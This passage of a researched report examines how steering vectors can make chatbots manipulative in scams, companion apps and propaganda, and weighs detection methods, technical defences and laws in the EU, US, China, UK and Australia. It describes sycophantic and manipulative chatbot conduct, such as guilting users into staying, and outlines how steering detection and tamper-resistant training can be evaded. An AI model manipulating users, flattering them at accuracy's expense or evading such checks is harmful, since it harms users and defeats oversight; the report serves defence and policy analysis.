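| Model | Vectors detected | Concepts named | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
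| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. Training also weakened the models in other ways. Even without steering, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, and Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A weaker version of the same training kept Gemma's detection rate while recovering some of the loss.

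Detection also depends on the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a signal-to-noise ratio to predict when it should work. For a single direction, it simplifies to:

SNR = α|v| / s

Here α and |v| are the steering strength and the vector's length, as before, and s is the standard deviation of ordinary activations along that direction. In the toy model, |v| is 2. If s is 1, an ideal detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% on clean inputs would catch about 9% of steered cases at a strength of 0.5 and 95% at 2. Detection on Gemma rose similarly with strength, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Warmth probably varies a lot between ordinary conversations, which would make s large and a warmth vector harder to detect than one for London, for example.

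The trained models also recognised only vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those from training. When the researchers computed vectors by less similar methods, detection fell below 10%. The researchers also injected each vector at a single token, whereas steering a chatbot normally means adding one at every token. Nobody knows how much that difference would help or hurt detection.

An auditor with access to an operator's system could still swap in a version of the same model trained to detect steering, leave the operator's other code running, and ask the model whether anything had been added to its activations. A developer could use the same method to check its own service for tampering. Neither would need the trained model for anything else, so its weaknesses would matter less.

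None of this helps a victim when the scammer controls the model. The scammer chooses which model to run and has no reason to pick one that reports steering. If a developer released a model with this training built in, the scammer could remove the training by fine-tuning, tell the model to deny being steered, filter the admission out of its replies or use a vector it doesn't recognise. The training might even make the model easier to steer.

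### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if it screens many services and few of them are steered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 95% of steered services and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and that one service in 1,000 is steered. Among 100,000 services, 100 are steered and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 that aren't. The share of alarms that are right is:

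95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

Only about 9% of alarms would be correct. The real share of steered services is unknown and could be far lower, since nobody has yet documented one in a scam or a companion app.

The hypothetical 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. The query tests use a cut-off of 0.05, so they wrongly flag about 5% of honest services by design, which would reduce the share of correct alarms to about 2%. Hidden system prompts would reduce that share much further. The steering-aware models raised no false alarms, but each test had only 125 clean inputs, so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. In a side experiment on where to inject the vector, Gemma wrongly reported steering 4% to 6% of the time.

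Repeating the test would help only if its mistakes were independent. In the example, a second independent test of the flagged services would bring the share of correct alarms to about 90%. But a service that fails one query test because of its system prompt will probably fail the next for the same reason.

Testing only services that are already under suspicion would help more. If one in ten of the services that users complain about were steered, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, largely because the complaints had already narrowed the search.

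### Looking for steering or for harm

For most purposes, investigators should look for harmful conduct first and its technical cause later. A chatbot that invents an emergency to get money does the same harm whether its frightened tone comes from a steering vector or a prompt, and a search for vectors would miss the prompted chatbot, which is probably far more common. People without access to the system's internals can also observe conduct, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they tested companion apps.

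Harmful conduct can be hard to recognise. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed nearly all of the romance-baiting dialogues. An investigator has a better chance of detecting it by reading the whole conversation, where a request for money after weeks of affection stands out, and by checking payment records, which don't depend on the chatbot's tone.

Looking for steering makes sense when the operator has to cooperate and has made a checkable claim. If an AI companion company tells a regulator that it runs an unmodified open-weight model with a particular system prompt, an auditor can compare the weights, read the code and use attestation to confirm that the same program serves the public. A vector labelled "affection" on the company's server would also be good evidence that the company chose the chatbot's manner deliberately. But the auditor would still need the conversations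 to show that the chatbot's manner had harmed anyone.

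## Choosing technical defences

Spotting manipulation helps only if someone can act on it, and who can act depends on where the chatbot runs. A developer can change a model before release, a host can close an account, and a phone or a bank can interrupt a scam. Users can be more careful if they know what a chatbot is being used to do.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to build its own defences into the model before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They listed terms such as "pathogen" and, in the strictest version, discarded every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged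 documents from the last stage of training and kept those it classed as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse on the subject than an unfiltered one and about as well on everything else. The effect of filtering largely survived fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. However, the models could still use such information when a document in the prompt contained it.

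O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not a lot, but they expect attackers to struggle to find good data. The dataset they used and its tests cost its makers over $200,000. Attackers who want to make a model warmer don't face this obstacle, because examples of warmth cost almost nothing, and both fine-tuning and steering need few of them.

Weapons knowledge is also easier to filter out of training data than emotional tone. A fact about a virus appears in a small share of documents, and most users never need it. Warmth appears throughout novels, letters, parenting forums and advice from nurses. A filter that removed it would remove much ordinary writing and leave a model that couldn't draft a condolence letter or calm a frightened patient. Urgency is no easier to filter out, since "go to hospital now" and "pay now" sound alike. A scammer's urgent message is harmful because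 the emergency is invented, and no filter on training data can stop a scammer from inventing one.

Experiments with toxic language suggest that filtering a manner of speaking out of training data can backfire. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added increasing amounts of toxic text to a model's training data. The model became more toxic, but once steered away from toxicity, it became less toxic than models that had seen less toxic text. Apparently, a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before anyone can steer it away from toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, though they call this speculation. If the same applies to manipulation, a model that had never read a scammer's messages might be worse at telling a worried user that a message is a scam.

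More precise filters do less unintended damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing single tokens instead of whole documents made it easier to train the model afterwards to refuse questions on the filtered subject. Token filtering helps when certain words identify a subject, but a sentence like "I'm so glad you wrote to me" contains no dangerous word to remove.

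Filtering might therefore keep some technical knowledge from a violent extremist, but it would barely reduce a chatbot's emotional influence in any of the three abuses.

### Making open weights harder to alter

Developers can also try to make a model's safety training survive later changes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had this kind of protection. They altered each model in nine ways and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a specific and convincing answer. Because a broken model is of little use to a criminal, they counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general-knowledge test.

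Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. One protected model did better than its unprotected version, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower, but the protection had cut its general knowledge score from about 45% to 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would release a model with that much damage. The 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, but in early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion were just as easy to alter.

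Protection worked better against a much weaker attack, where the best-tuned method cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Protection could therefore prevent some accidental damage when a company adapts a model for its own use, but it would not stop a determined criminal.

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would not prevent most emotional manipulation, because they work by preserving a model's refusals, and a model has no reason to refuse a request for an affectionate message. They would matter more for openly criminal requests, such as asking for help with fraud.

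*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes preventing unauthorised steering of capable open-weight models as an unsolved engineering problem. Prevention is difficult because the methods an honest operator uses to make a model safer can also make it less safe. Teaching models to notice steering made them easier to steer, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that models may need separate training to resist it.

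### Rules and monitors at hosts

Hosts can act only on what they can see. Those that distribute weights can see downloads. Those that rent out bare machines can see a customer's name and payment details, but normally not the conversations. Those that run the model for customers can read every message and activation.

All three can set usage rules and check customers' identities. A rule against deceiving users gives the host grounds to close an account, though it stops nobody by itself, and an identity check makes it harder for the same customer to come back. These measures work better against a companion company, which has a brand and a contract to lose, than against a scammer, who can give false details or move to private hardware.

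A host that runs the model can also monitor how people use it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude review its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

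At that rate, a host with a million harmless conversations a day would flag 10,000 of them, so it would need the priority scores to decide which to read. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it wouldn't reveal abuse that both miss. Romance-baiting might be an example, since ordinary filters did so badly on it. However, a model that reviews the whole conversation has a better chance of catching it than a filter that judges each message. If a host lets customers steer a model, the host should probably switch off the steering vector before the model reviews a conversation, because a model steered to be agreeable may judge its own conversation too leniently.

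Other monitors read activations. The simplest kind measures how far the activations h extend along the direction v for some trait:

score = (h · v) / |v|

In the toy model, the warmth vector was (2, 0, 0). Along that direction, the neutral passages' average of (1, 2, 2) scores 1, the warm passages' average of (3, 2, 2) scores 3, and the steered reply, (2, 3, 1), scores 2. An alarm set at 1.5 would catch the steered reply, but it would also go off at every warm passage, including a nurse's kind words to a patient. A warmth monitor measures tone but doesn't detect whether someone is abusing it. A sycophancy monitor would be more useful, because flattery at the expense of accuracy is a fault in almost any chatbot.

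Anthropic runs more advanced monitors in production that work by translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools are becoming more important because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's team, which studies how Anthropic's models work internally, does not yet consider the tools reliable enough as a primary defence, though. The team is mainly concerned with misconduct by the model itself, such as covering up a forbidden action. But when a companion chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving, it does so in plain text, so a host can catch it by reading the chat.

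Monitoring by hosts could therefore help most against engagement farming, and somewhat against scammers and extremists who use a hosted model. It can't cover anyone who runs a model privately.

### Steering against sycophancy

An operator can also use steering to protect users, by pushing a model away from sycophancy. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two small open-weight models factual questions and then politely doubted the answers. They trained simple classifiers to recognise from the activations when a model was giving in, and steered the attention heads where the classifiers worked best in the opposite direction. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful. These are the shares of correct answers that the models abandoned when the user expressed doubt:

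| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vectors in the attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Steering away from sycophancy | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering worked best in both models, but random vectors produced about a third as much improvement in Llama, so some of steering's effect may come from disturbing the model in general. The gains were mostly smaller on two other sets of questions. The system prompt also made the models' first answers more accurate, which steering hardly did, so operators have reason to try both.

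Steering against sycophancy can also make a model disagree too much. Buchan (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by giving Llama 3 8B both sides of each topic. Without steering, the model agreed with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs. Steering with a difference-of-means vector cut this kind of agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test that presented only the false side of each factual question would have missed this second drop.

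*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with ready-made vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. These vectors were not built to reduce sycophancy, but on average they achieved 68% of a purpose-built vector's effect in one model and 98% in another, Qwen3 32B. When steered towards the sceptic or the judge, Qwen3 32B still gave the correct answer to all 16 true and false claims. However, only eight of those claims were true, and a model that wrongly rejected 14% of true claims would still have about a 30% chance of getting all eight right.

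Protective steering might make a companion app colder, since subtracting the "loving" vector made Claude harsher as well as less sycophantic. A company that earns money from users' attachment has little reason to accept that without outside pressure. Protective steering can make an honest operator's chatbot safer, but it does nothing to stop scammers or extremists, who choose their own settings.

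### Scam warnings and payment delays

A scammer who runs a model on private hardware escapes all of these defences but still has to reach the victim and collect the money. Phones and messaging apps can check incoming messages, whichever model wrote them, and warn the recipient. If the app encrypts its messages, the check can run on the recipient's phone.

The filter tests by Gressel and colleagues suggest that this would catch a much larger share of tax scams than of romance-baiting scams. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a scam and that the phone uses Llama Guard. If all the scams were tax scams, about one warning in five would be right. If they were all romance-baiting scams, about one warning in 200 would be right, and people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

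A better detector would track the whole relationship and warn the user when a partner they have never met first mentions an investment or a ticket home. The warning might still fail if the user trusts the scammer more than the phone.

Banks can delay a suspicious payment, such as a large first transfer to a new account. This counters urgency by giving the victim time to calm down and ask someone else. In the earlier example, steering raised the chance of payment by a tenth, so an automated gang defrauded 1,100 people instead of 1,000. A delay would cancel that gain if it led one in eleven victims to call off the payment. If it led a third to do so, the number defrauded would fall to about 730.

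These figures are invented, and the real effect depends on how many victims change their minds. A delay should work best against fake tax demands and emergencies, which one phone call can expose. Someone who has loved a fake partner for months may still confirm the payment the next day. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, so banks have to choose carefully which payments to hold.

Neither measure does much about the other two abuses. A companion app's subscription is an ordinary payment, and an extremist recruiter may never ask for money.

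### Telling users what they are talking to

The simplest protection for users is a label saying that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label in July 2026 with 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim.

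| What participants saw | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no practical difference to persuasion, to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or to how manipulative they found it. People probably learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. A label also made no significant difference to persuasion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), where written policy messages shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by 9.7 points on average.

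Disclosing the instructions halved the effect. People who saw them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder. The reduction appeared on all 60 policy issues in the study. When Costello and colleagues told participants the model's goal in advance, its effect on conspiracy beliefs did not weaken significantly. The two results may not conflict, because Costello and colleagues' experiment could not have reliably detected even a halving, and their participants didn't learn that the chatbot had orders to conceal anything.

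The main weakness of disclosing intent is that it depends on an honest operator. Scammers won't publish their instructions, and a company could mislead users about its aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want binding disclosures that outsiders can audit, which the law would have to require. They also warn that people who see the notice many times, as users of a companion app would, may stop paying attention to it. Their chatbot used facts to persuade people, so the result may not hold for one that relies on affection.

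A plain AI label could be more effective in a romance scam than it was in this trial, because the victim believes the partner is human. The scammer won't add one, so the messaging app would have to detect the chatbot itself.

### Reminders, breaks and easier exits

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI does not prevent attachment either. Participants in the steering trial knew the chatbot was an AI, and some still grew attached to it. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, therefore suggests reminding users repeatedly that they are talking to an AI, including during emotional conversations.

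American researchers Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius warn that people who get emotional support from a companion chatbot may find it painful to be reminded that it isn't human, and that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026). No trial supports either the case for reminders or the case against them. Until someone runs one, it would be safer to avoid sending reminders to people in distress.

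Forced breaks would limit people's time on an app, but perhaps not their attachment. In the steering trial, attachment grew even though the daily conversations were short. Breaks also wouldn't stop people from confiding in a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. Since steering for warmth raised that comfort only slightly, making a chatbot colder would do little to protect people's personal information.

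Making conversations easier to leave would address the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues documented. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studies teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends letting conversations end naturally, never implying that the chatbot has needs the user must meet, and letting users delete the chatbot's memories of them. None of these proposals has been tested in a trial, but the first has indirect support, because people left much sooner after a neutral farewell than after a manipulative one.

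### Matching defences to three cases

The best defence depends mostly on who controls the chatbot. The table assumes that the companion company rents bare machines and that the propagandist runs chatbots through social media accounts. Most of the ratings are judgements. Only those for labels and disclosed instructions come from trials that tested the defence on people, and those trials were about political opinions.

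| Defence | Scammer on private hardware | Companion company on rented servers | Propagandist on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none, except for technical knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | Weak | Almost none | Weak |
| Host rules and customer checks | None | Moderate, if the host enforces them | Weak |
| Monitoring by the host | None | Strong only if the host also runs the model | Only if they use a hosted model |
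| Steering against sycophancy | None | Moderate, if the company agrees | None |
| Scam warnings on phones and apps | Good for fast scams, poor for romance | None | Weak |
| Payment delays | Probably the strongest | None | None |
| AI label | Possibly useful, if the app can add it | Weak | Weak |
| Disclosing the chatbot's instructions | None | Promising but untested | Strong, if someone can enforce it |
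| Easier exits | None | Promising but untested | None |

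## Applying the law to developers, hosts and operators

Honest labels, disclosed instructions and easy exits protect users only if operators have to provide them, which depends largely on the law. Three cases show how far existing rules reach: an anonymous scammer runs an open-weight model on private hardware, a registered company steers the model behind its companion app to make users more attached to it, and a developer publishes a model's weights, which other people misuse. As of December 2026, the company faces the largest number of enforceable rules, and the developer faces few. The scammer breaks several laws but is hard to find.

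### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the part of Article 5 that covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", along with subliminal ones. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guidance. To prove a breach, an authority has to show that:

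1. the system used such a technique;
2. the aim or effect was to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. the person therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
4. that decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that all the conditions must be met at once. A romance scam meets them easily, since the victim is deceived into sending money and loses it. But the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover has little effect on a scammer nobody can identify, and fraud was already a crime.

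The companion app is a harder case. A vector labelled "affection" would help show what the company intended, but warmth is not manipulative in itself. A message that makes users feel guilty for leaving fits the first condition better. The authority would then have to prove significant harm, and a few extra messages would hardly count. The trial evidence of dependency is too weak to prove such harm for a typical user, although the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, allow for harm that builds up over time. A stronger case might involve a user who spent their savings on in-app purchases, or who stopped taking medication because a sycophantic companion approved.

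A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists these as age, disability and specific social or economic situations. Under this ban, the authority does not have to prove a manipulative technique, but it still has to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm. The recitals give extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a social or economic situation, so an adult whose only vulnerability is loneliness may not be covered.

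Other EU laws might fill part of the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But that law defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, so it may not cover an app where people talk only to a chatbot.

The developer in the third case probably does not breach Article 5 by publishing a general-purpose model, because the manipulation comes from what someone else does with it.

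### What operators must disclose in the EU

Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. The companion company can comply by labelling its chatbot as an AI, and can still steer the chatbot's emotional tone. Article 50 does not require it to reveal its system prompt or steering vector, although in the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, only disclosing the chatbot's instructions weakened its influence.

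The article also requires a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Of these duties, the EU delayed only this one. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start. The duty now covers both. The mark could help a messaging app recognise text from a compliant service, but someone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave out the software that adds it.

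### Whether steering makes someone a model provider

The AI Act also places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits this to changes that use more than one third of the original model's training compute.

A steering vector uses far less. Suppose an operator makes one by running 10,000 passages of 300 tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters. That is 3 million tokens, and processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

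2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the model also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about five million times the number needed for the vector. Eight data-centre GPUs, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take more than eight years to perform that many.

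Fine-tuning for warmth also falls far below the threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues used 3,667 replies. If each had 500 tokens and the training went through them ten times, fine-tuning the same model would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 1/270,000 of the threshold.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed figure instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is one third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, and one third of 10²³ for all others. Even the lower figure is about 80,000 times the compute the vector needed.

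Compute is meant to indicate how much a modification changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is a poor guide to misuse, because removing a model's safety training also takes little compute. Even if the companion company stays below the high compute threshold for becoming a model provider, Articles 5 and 50 still apply to it, because it provides the app, which the Act treats as an AI system separate from the model inside it. If it did become a model provider, its new duties would cover only the modification and would mostly consist of paperwork.

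### What developers of open models owe

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly seven times that threshold.

Developers of such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses open-source developers from the first two duties if they publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Some recent Chinese licences have this requirement, according to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

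The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The 70-billion-parameter example falls below this threshold, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but Kirk and colleagues changed how attached people felt by steering a model of that size.

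For models above the line, the EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That could cover a model that made mass radicalisation or fraud much easier, but it fits a single companion app less well. Developers can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

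The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. It gained its full powers to investigate and punish them on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the developers of many open models in the steering studies do not yet have to meet even these duties.

Hosts have lighter duties than operators. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores customers' material is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The law also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store. A host that rents a server to a scammer therefore faces little legal risk until someone reports the scam.

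### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

American states regulate companion chatbots more directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines them as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not limit how affectionate a chatbot may be with an adult.

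New York's first AI companion law is similar. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both states have since passed stricter laws that deal with emotional design. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) forbids chatbots from making emotional appeals to minors, flattering them, claiming to have human emotions or implying a personal relationship. Chatbots also may not use personal matters that a minor shared with them more than twelve hours earlier. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

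California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to have emotions, encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, discouraging breaks or using excessive flattery. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

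| Law | Whom it protects | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | All users | 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's ban on unsafe features | Minors, and users whose age the operator hasn't checked | 1 January 2027 |
| California's Adam's Law | Minors, and users whose age the operator hasn't determined | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |

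The two stricter laws regulate what a chatbot says to the user, however it was produced. This makes them well suited to emotional manipulation, because a prosecutor can rely on transcripts without having to prove that the service is steered. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so one such violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million.

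Neither law does much for adults once an operator has checked their age. The main trials of steered warmth and manipulative goodbyes studied adults, so the best evidence concerns people these laws mostly leave out. California's special rules for minors also appear to lapse for six months. Adam's Law deletes the ones in SB 243, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until July.

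These laws apply to whoever provides the chatbot to users, which probably excludes a developer that only publishes weights. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly defines an operator more broadly, as anyone who "develops, deploys, or makes" a companion product available in the state. Even this definition might not cover the developer of a general-purpose model that someone else turned into a companion.

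State laws may also face federal challenges in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to contest state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds. An executive order cannot override state law in the way an act of Congress can, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. New York's ban could be vulnerable because it restricts flattery and "personal opinions" and covers almost any general chatbot as well as companion apps.

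### Consumer protection and the FTC

General consumer law protects adults too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. An AI companion that misleads a user about their subscription would be an easy case. If a companion were only very affectionate, harm would be hard to prove, as in the EU.

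In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If the states win, prosecutors could use the same laws against a manipulative companion app without waiting for a statute that specifically protects adults.

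An FTC case about a writing tool suggests that developers face less legal risk. In 2024 the agency issued an order against Rytr, whose software could generate fake reviews, arguing that the company had given others the means to deceive. It set the order aside in December 2025, saying that the complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened innovation. If the agency will not hold a company responsible for a tool that could write fake reviews, it is unlikely to pursue one for publishing a general-purpose model.

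### China's rules on human-like services

China's ban on AI services that lead to emotional dependence comes closest to outlawing steering for attachment. Under the draft rules that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, providers could not aim to replace human contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. They also had to remind users to pause after two hours and let them leave easily. The draft protected adults as well as children and, like the newer American laws, applied regardless of the technique the provider used.

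The draft covered services offered to the public in mainland China, so it would not have covered a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and steers it for users elsewhere. Enforcement also depends on how officials interpret "dependence", which the steering trial shows is hard to measure even with weekly questionnaires. Under a strict reading, people could lose companions that they value and that do them no harm.

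### Making banks and platforms answer for scams

When a scammer can't be found, the law can require someone else to compensate the victim. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. This gives banks a reason to question suspicious payments, and a separate rule lets them hold such payments for up to 72 hours longer than usual.

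These rules apply in the same way whether a person, a prompted chatbot or a steered one persuaded the victim. They cover only payments within the UK and exclude cryptocurrency, so a victim of romance-baiting who moves money to their own cryptocurrency account and then to a fake trading platform may get nothing back. A bank can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

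The UK's Online Safety Act requires social media and messaging services to assess and reduce the risk of fraud on their services. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These duties will be hard to meet for romance scams, because each affectionate message looks innocent by itself.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, sets common duties for banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Penalties can exceed A$50 million. The duties bind an industry only after the government designates it, and victims get compensation only if a business failed in its duties. British victims do not have to prove such a failure, so they are more likely to be paid. The Australian law puts more pressure than the British rules on the platforms where scammers build trust in the weeks before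 a victim makes a payment.

### Which rules reach whom

| Rule | Anonymous scammer | Registered companion app | Developer of an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud law | Applies, if police can find them | Only if it deceives users for gain | Rarely |
| EU ban on manipulation | On paper | Yes, with proof of significant harm | Probably not |
| EU disclosure duties | On paper | Yes | Not for publishing weights alone |
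| EU duties on general-purpose models | No | Only after very heavy retraining | Yes, but lighter for most open-source models |
| California and New York companion laws | On paper | Yes, with limits on emotional design from 2027 | Probably not |
| China's rules on human-like services | On paper, for services in China | Yes, for services in China | Probably not |
| British and Australian scam rules | Indirectly, through banks and platforms | No | No |

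Enforcement fails against the scammer and the company for different reasons. The scammer is hard to identify and often out of reach, since many scam centres are in countries whose police cannot or will not close them. Evidence against the company is hard to get because the conversations are private and the company holds the records. Regulators can demand those records, but they first need a reason to investigate. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the AI Act covers companies anywhere that put AI on the EU market, but it is harder to collect a fine from a foreign company with no European office.

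With the developer, there is usually no violation to enforce, and a court could not retrieve the copies anyway.

### The dispute over open weights

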